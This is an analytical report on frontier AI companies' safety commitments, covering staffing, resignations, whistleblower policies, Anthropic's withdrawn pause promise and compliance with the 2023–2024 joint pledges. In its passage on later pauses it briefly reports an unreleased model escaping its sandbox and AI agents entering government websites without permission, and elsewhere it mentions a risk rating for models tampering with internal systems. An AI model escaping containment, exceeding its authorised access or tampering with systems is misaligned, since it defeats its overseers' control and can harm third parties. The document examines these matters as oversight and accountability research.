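No comparable count for 2026 has appeared, but an April review of hiring projected that research fellowships in AI safety would train 2,000 to 2,500 people this year. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so a lack of interested beginners doesn't explain the companies' small safety teams. Experienced researchers who can supervise beginners are much scarcer. That explains part of the staff shortage, though a rich company can hire them from other employers.

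### Who the companies are hiring

Job advertisements show what kinds of staff a company wants to hire. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, analysed the openings at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in early March 2026.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
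| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Sales had become the largest category of job openings at both companies. Technical jobs that help customers use AI grew fastest, from 5% to 11% of openings at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI.

Denain and Hutcheson do not report safety openings separately, but their figures give a rough idea of the number. OpenAI's 21 chip design openings made up 3% of its listings, which implies about 700 listings in total, about 50 of them in research. Most openings for safety researchers would be among those 50.

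Intelligibberish reported that OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 employees by the end of 2026. The weak figures above suggest that it had 200 safety staff among 4,500 employees, or 4.4%. To keep that share, it would need about 156 more safety staff among its 3,500 new hires. If those hires matched the mix of jobs in the March listings, about 245 of them would be researchers, and nearly two-thirds of those researchers would have to work on safety. It seems unlikely that OpenAI intended to hire in that proportion, so the safety share of its workforce has probably fallen.

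This is only an inference about direction. Denain and Hutcheson caution that postings describe jobs a company wants to fill, not its current staff, and that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. Companies may also recruit well-known researchers without advertising. A company with a new product to sell can need hundreds of salespeople without moving anyone off safety research.

### Resignations as a second measure

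People who resign in protest know far more about a company than outsiders do, and they give up a salary and often shares to leave. That sacrifice is evidence of what they believe, but what it shows about the company depends on why they left.

Researchers often leave AI companies for better offers. Fortune (2025) described fierce competition for AI researchers, in which Google DeepMind reportedly used noncompete clauses to keep some of them from joining rivals for six to 12 months. A low number of departures from Google DeepMind would therefore be weak evidence that its staff are content. Departures can also move safety researchers between companies without reducing the number in the industry. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, complaining that OpenAI put "shiny products" ahead of safety.

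*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that several researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026 and issued public warnings. Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research team, wrote that "the world is in peril" and described constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. Zoe Hitzig, formerly of OpenAI, warned that AI could manipulate its users, according to the blog Future Humanism. A month earlier, OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, although the company gave a different reason. Only Sharma's warning seems to concern catastrophic harm, and it is vague about what Anthropic did wrong.

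Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he feared that AI could cause human extinction, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reported that his post about the resignation drew 159 million views. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He was not safety staff, so his departure very slightly raised the safety share of Anthropic's workforce, which shows how little that share can reveal.

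An AI company's warnings can also serve as marketing, as Newton notes, but someone who has just quit the company is harder to suspect of that motive. The resignation is good evidence that at least one well-informed insider took the danger seriously and did not think staying at Anthropic was the right response. It isn't evidence that most of his colleagues agreed.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit the following month and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants.

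These cases don't show how often safety staff leave. Companies with thousands of employees lose people every month, and most of those who leave don't write publicly about it. A useful measure would compare the share of safety staff who leave each year with the share of other researchers who do, but outsiders don't have either number.

### Closing a team or spreading its work

OpenAI has closed or merged safety teams at least three times. The first was the Superalignment team in May 2024. In February 2026 it ended its Mission Alignment team, which promoted the goal that advanced AI should benefit humanity. The team had seven members and had lasted 16 months, according to Intelligibberish's *The Guard Dog and the Fortune Teller*, which mocks the company's reported description of the change as a "routine reorganization". OpenAI moved the members to other work, and their leader, Josh Achiam,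 became "chief futurist", to study how the world will change in response to AI. In July 2026 OpenAI merged safety with research under a new vice-president, and Heidecke, its head of safety, left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

There are reasonable arguments for dispersing a safety team among a company's other teams, so that safety becomes part of everyone's job. Colleagues can easily ignore a separate team or leave safety entirely to it. Safety researchers who sit with the people training a model can also influence it earlier than those who test the finished product. The danger is that dispersed researchers answer to managers whom the company rewards for releasing models, and that no senior person is left whose only job is to argue for safety.

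If OpenAI really was spreading safety work through the company, the work should have continued, most of the people should have stayed, and somebody should still be able to stop a release. There is decent evidence that the work continued, including alignment research. Two years after the Superalignment team closed, OpenAI could still list eight subteams and projects in technical safety, several of them on problems that team had studied.

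The other evidence is less favourable. Sutskever, Leike and Heidecke all left around the time of a reorganisation. The Superalignment team had also struggled for months to get computing power before it closed, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to strengthen safety everywhere. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group on whether to stop a release, and the Future of Life Institute recommends that they give up this power. Embedded safety researchers can give advice, but their numbers matter less if the executives who want to release a model also make the final decision about its safety.

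The end of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team is weaker evidence than the team's name suggests, because its seven people were less than 0.2% of the company's staff and technical research was not their main task. July's merger may be far more important. OpenAI answered the Institute's survey before the merger, so its answer to the same question in the next index should show which of the eight teams survived. Dispersing safety researchers also makes headcounts harder to check, because one researcher in each of 20 product groups is harder for an outsider to find than a team named on a website.

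### Whether leavers may speak

Before May 2024, former OpenAI employees who criticized the company risked losing their shares under its exit agreements, so outsiders could infer very little from a lack of public criticism. The dispute over those agreements led to a campaign in June 2024 for a "right to warn" about AI risks.

Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements the following month. No law required this, and the company gave up a way to silence critics, so the move was a better sign than a general statement about openness. But the scandal at OpenAI had just made such clauses embarrassing, and renouncing them was an easy way for a competitor to look good.

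OpenAI told the Institute that it no longer uses non-disparagement clauses unless they bind both sides. Its confidentiality clauses may still limit some public disclosures, though not reports inside the company or to regulators. Meta has gone further in enforcing its agreements, obtaining an emergency arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, from promoting a critical memoir, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The dispute does not concern catastrophic risk, but a safety researcher thinking of leaving Meta would surely notice it.

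Since January 2026, California has protected certain employees of frontier developers who tell the authorities about a substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who reported the concern. Illinois has passed similar rules. These protections help regulators learn about dangers but do not guarantee employees the right to tell the public.

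The Institute scored company whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. Two of these criteria are directly relevant to whether outsiders will hear from former employees.

| Score out of 10 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Confidentiality agreements cannot block safety reports | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for going to the media when other channels fail | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

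Anthropic has the highest average score but got zero for protecting people who go to the media as a last resort. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own, so Google's full marks for that protection are based partly on what it told the Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their policies, which at least lets employees and outsiders hold the companies to the wording.

A good policy can still fail in practice, and all nine companies scored zero for tracking how many whistleblower reports they receive, how the cases end and whether the whistleblowers suffer retaliation. The Institute found no public record of whistleblowers, retaliation or disputes over confidentiality at DeepSeek or Z.ai. Neither company has a public whistleblowing policy, so the absence of known cases could mean that employees have no complaints or that they have no safe way to make them.

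## Anthropic's promise to pause, and its withdrawal in 2026

Anthropic made the best-known pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if adequate safeguards are not ready, in September 2023. The commitment was part of the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and Anthropic withdrew it on 24 February 2026. Chips and staff cost an AI company money from the day it assigns them to safety, but a company that promises to pause gives up almost nothing until it has a dangerous model and no adequate safeguards for it. Keeping the promise could then mean losing its place in the industry.

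### How the 2023 policy worked

Under the RSP, Anthropic would test its models for dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. If a model passed a threshold, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If it could not get those safeguards ready in time, it would pause.

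Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, and ASL-3 covered more dangerous ones. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had described these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because safeguards for models several generations away were hard to specify. The promise therefore had the least detail on these later models, which were the most likely to require a pause.

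The first version also required a full round of tests every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had fallen short in small ways during the first year. It had finished one round three days late, run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to design the tests in one domain to establish a required safety margin. But it also relaxed the rules it had broken, extending the testing interval to six months and dropping the fixed safety margin.

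### The escape clause

The promise always had an exception, which grew between versions, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. In the second version, of October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also have to press the US government to regulate the risk.

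The second condition required only an ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards, not a bad actor as the first did. It was quite likely to be met in an industry where several companies are a few months apart.

People still disagree about how binding the promise was. Anthropic had presented the RSP as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, calls the old pause commitments "implied", but some critics say they were stronger. Williams and Freund think the exception made every commitment conditional in principle, but that many people took the promise to be binding and Anthropic failed to correct them. As with OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its compute, Anthropic got credit for what people thought it had promised, although it was bound only by the literal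 wording.

### What the promise produced

The policy changed what Anthropic built. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models. These include classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic credits the RSP with pushing it to develop the safeguards. It also applied safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold, which a company looking for excuses would not have done. Anthropic says the burden was reasonable, so this is good evidence that it would accept a moderate burden, but not that it would accept a very heavy one.

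Shortly beforehand, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic had made the standard easier to meet by excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that misuse was more likely to come from a universal jailbreak than from a stolen model, and that few employees could steal one. These reasons are plausible, but a company that sets its own standard can find plausible reasons to relax it.

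The safeguards also had a large gap. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) states that the bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Outsiders know this because Anthropic disclosed it in August 2026.

The RSP influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. By early 2026, Williams and Freund counted 11 companies that had followed Anthropic. Legislators later made the practice a legal requirement.

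### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is a complete rewrite of the policy. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what the company thinks the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Models without adequate safeguards | Pause, subject to the escape clause | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
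| ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft by state-level attackers | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended to the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | A written case that Anthropic has made the risks acceptable | A "strong argument" for safety, recommended to the whole industry |
| Overall level of risk | No regular public assessment | A Risk Report every three to six months |
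| Future safety work | Broad standards, largely undefined | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals |

A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic must estimate the danger that remains after its safeguards, explain why the benefits justify it, and say when it thinks the risk is high in absolute terms. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide. The Trust helps choose the board and has no financial stake in the company.

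Outside review is mandatory only if a report covers a model that could dramatically speed up research and omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Regulators would receive some of the content anyway. Williams and Freund note that it broadly matches what developers must report under Californian and European rules, so Anthropic's main voluntary step is publishing it.

The Roadmap's goals include keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for signs of sabotage. Anthropic says it will grade its progress openly and try not to weaken goals simply because it can't reach them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished one goal in October 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system to find ways around its bioweapon classifiers and compared the results with those of the outsiders it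 pays to look for such flaws. Anthropic sets, changes and grades these goals itself, so an early finish might mean that it worked fast or that the goal was easy.

Two promises to delay remain in an appendix. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for safety, Anthropic will delay until it can match them. A third clause commits it to a significant effort to copy a competitor's better safeguard at similar or lower cost, but doesn't require it to delay until it has done so.

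Both delays apply when waiting is relatively low-risk for Anthropic. A company far ahead can wait without being overtaken, and one whose competitors are all careful has less reason to fear that they will take advantage of the delay. Anthropic therefore has less reason to break these promises than the old one, which makes them more believable but weaker evidence that it is willing to make sacrifices. The delays may also never apply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic itself judges whether the conditions hold.

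### Later versions and a moving threshold

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April, version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause even when the policy did not require it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was still current in early December, states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations. Any company is free to consider pausing, so this commits Anthropic to very little.

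Since version 3.2, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. This is an improvement because people who do not profit from a release can now call for scrutiny of it. In version 3.4, however, Anthropic weakened its promise on internal access, committing to share fully unredacted reports with at least 200 employees rather than with all staff with regular clearance. It cited the need to protect highly sensitive information as the company grew.

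Anthropic repeatedly changed its threshold for automating AI research. Until February 2026, the first threshold was a model that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Version 3.0 replaced this with a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. By July, the threshold would be met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation and in a way that suggested further acceleration. Anthropic specified that steady progress would not count, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI.

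This last detail could matter soon. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the increase to AI itself. That does not prove that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, which concerns overall ability and compares today's pace with progress made without much help from AI. But the estimate is close enough to the threshold that the exact wording, which Anthropic controls, could affect whether it counts as crossed.

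### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic argues from the premise that the danger depends on every developer, so the total risk is what matters to society. This is true, but it does not show that one company's restraint is useless, because a leading developer contributes a substantial part of the total.

The second premise is that a company that pauses alone would let less careful companies take the lead and set the pace of development. The company that paused would then lose its ability to do safety research on the best models and to influence policy. Anthropic repeated the point in June, warning that slowing down alone could backfire, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

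This premise requires other companies' risk to rise by more than Anthropic's falls. Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic's models carry a 4% risk of causing a catastrophe and all other companies' models together carry 6%, for a total of roughly 10%. If Anthropic stopped, its 4% would disappear, and the world would become less safe only if the others' risk rose above 10%, an increase of about two-thirds. That might happen if competitors depended on Anthropic's safety research or hurried to take over its customers, but it is less plausible for a pause of a few weeks.

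People also disagree about how Anthropic's presence affects the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the company starts a "race to the top", in which recruits choose it for its responsible practices and competitors copy those practices to win them back. He concedes that leading also speeds up the field, and that the mechanism still works to some extent when the company is behind. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that competitors copy the speed along with the safeguards, and that even Anthropic's safeguards are woefully inadequate. If he is right, staying at the front does far too little good to support the argument against pausing.

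Anthropic also found that its thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended. Anthropic took precautions anyway, but it says that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. This ambiguity is a good reason to doubt that thresholds can produce agreement across an industry. It is a weaker reason to drop a pause commitment, because a company can promise to stop when it cannot rule out danger.

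The last premise is that a company has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so means paying for very expensive safeguards or stopping work. Anthropic's records from February 2026 show how much discretion it had in making that decision. On 10 February it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first threshold for automating research, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It abolished the threshold two weeks later.

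The timing looks bad, though crossing that threshold would not alone have forced a pause. Anthropic would have had to write a case about the risk of models pursuing their own goals, and it had already published a report on sabotage that covered similar ground. Still, a company's temptation to decide that its model has not crossed a threshold is as much a reason to let someone else decide as it is to remove the penalty. Anthropic accepts that outside bodies would ideally judge such questions, but says no well-established organisations yet review companies' risk reports.

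A single company may also be unable to put some of the safeguards in place by itself. Anthropic cites a study by the research institute RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable states is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company that promised to stop until that protection existed could be stopped indefinitely.

### What Anthropic's critics wanted instead

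Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but warmed to it on closer reading. In their view, Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause when the time came, or dropped it openly. They prefer the third option because using the clause would have tempted Anthropic to understate the extra risk from its models, and because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

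Their remaining objections are substantial. Without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so would damage its reputation less. A pause would also have shown governments far more forcefully than a published report that the company thought the danger was real. Other companies might cite Anthropic to justify weakening their own frameworks, without copying its Risk Reports. And Anthropic could have made unconditional promises that were easy to keep, such as minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals or board approval before it releases very capable models.

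The first Risk Reports partly address the complaint that Anthropic assesses its own work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August divides its case on misaligned models into numbered claims that critics can challenge one by one. In the same report, Anthropic disclosed the gap in its bioweapon classifiers and raised its rating for one category of risk, which includes models tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). These admissions were embarrassing, so they are decent evidence of candour, but outsiders still see only what the company finds and chooses to disclose.

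### Competitor clauses at other companies

Other companies have also made their safeguards depend on what their competitors do. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, ruled out further development of any model that remained at the highest danger level after safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 clause, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them.

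Google DeepMind weakened its language earlier. In May 2024 it wrote that if a model neared a danger threshold before safeguards were ready, it would put development or release on hold or take other steps to keep the model from crossing the threshold without them. In February 2025 it replaced this with a response plan that "may involve" a hold. It also presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. A year later, Anthropic set out a more detailed version of this idea, dividing its policy into company plans and industry recommendations.

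Meta's February 2025 framework has the firmest wording of the three. Meta promised to stop developing a model if it reached the "critical" threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. But a model is critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta's would arguably not be unique, and the company would not have to stop.

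If each company has a clause that lets it relax its safeguards when another does, one careless developer can release all of them from their promises. Careful companies need some protection against careless ones, but the more companies adopt such clauses, the less anyone can rely on their promises in a close race.

### Promises whose cost comes later

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, after disclosing that its AI agents had entered government websites without permission, OpenAI halted training of its most advanced models until it was confident of additional safeguards (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Both pauses came after OpenAI had lost control of its own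 systems, when continuing would have been hard to defend.

Anthropic's pause is a better test because, according to Amodei, it followed no such incident. On 30 November, nine months after withdrawing its promise, the company announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial, given how close competitors are. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The company will also wait 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged the competitive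 disadvantage of slowing down.

The delay is a sacrifice if Anthropic would otherwise have started in November, which outsiders cannot easily confirm. Investors did not seem to mind, as the shares closed almost 16% higher that day. Amodei announced the delay in an essay proposing federal legislation, so Anthropic may have been acting partly in anticipation of such a law. Even so, the delay weakens the case against one company pausing alone. Anthropic evidently thinks it can stop for six weeks without letting less careful companies determine the future, so it could have promised short pauses in February instead of none.

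The 2023 promise immediately brought Anthropic recruits, goodwill and influence over later laws. The sacrifice would have come years later, when the company had far more revenue to lose and more competitors ready to take it. By then Anthropic's leaders could rewrite the promise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the Trust, and the company need not publish the new version until the day it takes effect.

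A notice period would have made the promise much stronger. If Anthropic had bound itself in 2023 to give a year's warning before weakening the policy, the pause commitment would have stayed in force until February 2027. The company would have had to apply it or openly invoke the escape clause during the year its models sped up its own research.

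## The joint pledges of 2023 and 2024, and who kept them

AI companies often argue that being careful would put them at a disadvantage unless their competitors were careful too. A joint pledge partly addresses this concern because every signatory promises the same precautions at the same time. Several leading AI companies have signed two such pledges, one with the White House in July 2023 and one with the British and South Korean governments in May 2024. Neither carries penalties, but outsiders have compared what the companies promised with what they later published.

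### What companies promised the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a three-page text containing eight commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models and let outside experts do so, share information about dangers with governments and each other, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to make AI-generated sound and images identifiable, report what their models can and can't do, research risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

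The pledges on red-teaming and weight security are the most relevant to catastrophic risk. The companies agreed to test whether their models could help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons or cyberattacks, and whether the models could copy themselves. Weight security matters because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards.

The pledge set no deadlines. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company that never built a model more powerful than GPT-4 had promised very little. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

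Companies signed largely in anticipation of regulation. In the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), officials wrote that they were working with companies on immediate steps while the administration moved "urgently on regulatory action". The signatories said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Declining a public invitation from the White House would also have been awkward for any company, whatever it thought about catastrophic risk. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a company took the risk seriously, and its later conduct is better evidence.

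### What the signatories could show

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories. The researchers used the pledge's own wording to divide its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights to the staff who need it. Two of them separately answered every question for every company, agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and settled the rest with their co-authors. A company earned a point only if it had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024.

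The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores varied even more across the eight commitments than across most of the companies.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Identifying AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
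| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The two figures for weight security differ only because the paper gives Palantir full marks in the detailed scores but zero in the text. Weight security is the weakest commitment by either figure.

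Companies did best on commitments that took little effort or helped their business. All 16 described their models' capabilities, which also helps market the models. Fourteen got full marks for identifying AI-generated media, but several make no audio or visual models and so had nothing to label. Without that commitment, the overall average falls to 47%. On the more demanding questions, only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every kind of risk in the pledge. They were also the only two to show they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

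A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which is weaker than finding that a company broke its word. Companies have a good reason to keep some security measures secret, but at least one company met each of the three criteria on weight security, so some disclosure is possible. Wang and colleagues also note that some signatories hardly develop models at all. Meta does develop models, however, and it scored zero.

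The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already matched the pledge more closely. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the pledge may have changed their behaviour, or the companies already doing these things may have been the first to sign.

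The scores also stop just before the threat of federal regulation began to recede in 2025. The companies' commitments remained in place after that, so a second round of scoring would help show which companies had acted mainly to prepare for a law.

### The Seoul pledge and its deadline

The Seoul pledge is easier to check because it included a deadline and a document to publish. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed each signatory to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next AI summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If its safeguards could not keep risks below those thresholds, the company would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all". Signatories could change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

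Sixteen organisations signed in May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Governments had been asking developers for safety policies for some time. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) says that officials had encouraged frontier developers to publish theirs before the first AI summit that November.

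But governments had not been good at enforcing earlier promises. At the 2023 summit, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access. Companies at the Seoul summit a month later therefore had little reason to fear consequences if they broke another promise.

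Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier company among the original signatories, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). MLex (2025) reported that the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI and the American companies Nvidia and Magic joined in February 2025, days before the French summit. Alibaba and DeepSeek had still not signed by June 2026, but this is weaker evidence about them than it would be about an American company. The Future of Life Institute points out that Chinese companies tend to show cooperation by following draft laws and government standards, while voluntary commitments are more common in the United States.

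The deadline was 10 February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from early 2025, shows where each of the 20 signatories stood around then.

| Published by early 2025 | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| A draft framework | xAI | None |
| A related document | IBM, Samsung | None |
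| No framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

The list does not show exactly who met the deadline, and one or two of the frameworks may have been slightly late. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was about AI that runs on its devices.

By this count, nine of the original 16 kept the central promise, more or less on time. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test nine days after the deadline and concluded that ten of the 16 had not fulfilled the whole pledge. The ten included Meta, which had published a framework. Six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The counts differ mainly because a company can publish a framework without including everything it promised.

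The promise was also much easier for some companies to keep. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their frameworks in 2023, so in Seoul they promised what they had largely done already. The pledge probably had more influence on companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which published their first frameworks afterwards.

### Late and missing frameworks

xAI gave itself until 10 May 2025 to finish its draft. It missed that date too, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. The finished framework from xAI (2025) carries the date 20 August, more than six months after the Seoul deadline. By then the European Union's duties for the most advanced models had been in force for 18 days, and xAI had signed up to the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. The timing doesn't prove that the company wrote the framework for European regulators, but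 it makes it hard to credit the Seoul pledge.

The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 published frameworks, including xAI's draft. No other company had joined them by December, when METR named the same 12.

Z.ai and Mistral had still not published frameworks in June 2026, more than two years after signing. Mistral may have given one to the EU's AI Office, as required by the EU's Code of Practice, which it also signed, but in Seoul it had promised to publish one. Some of the other companies without frameworks could argue that the pledge covered only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and that they have none. That is a reasonable excuse for a framework with little in it, but every signatory had promised to produce one.

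The missing frameworks are better evidence of how seriously companies take catastrophic risk than the published ones, because writing a document of 10 or 20 pages takes a company very little effort. A company that promised a framework and did not produce it in two years probably gave the risk a low priority, while publishing one shows only that a company made that small effort.

### What the frameworks contain

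The Seoul text called for thresholds and a commitment to stop, and METR's December 2025 comparison allows a rough check of the frameworks against it. Of the 12 frameworks, nine had thresholds for dangerous abilities, nine had conditions for halting a model's release, and eight had conditions for halting its development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's had none. Two months later Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, so the count of six is now too high.

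*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, 2025) graded the same 12 companies more severely, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken its own rules.

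It may be unfair to hold an industry this young to standards that airlines and nuclear plants developed over decades, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural. So they also compare companies with the best existing practice in the industry. A company that copied that practice on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median. On governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. Technical difficulty can't explain the governance gap, because a company doesn't need new science to appoint a risk officer or let auditors in.

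These scores measure what companies have written down. A company could follow a vague framework carefully or ignore a precise one.

### How the AI Safety Index works

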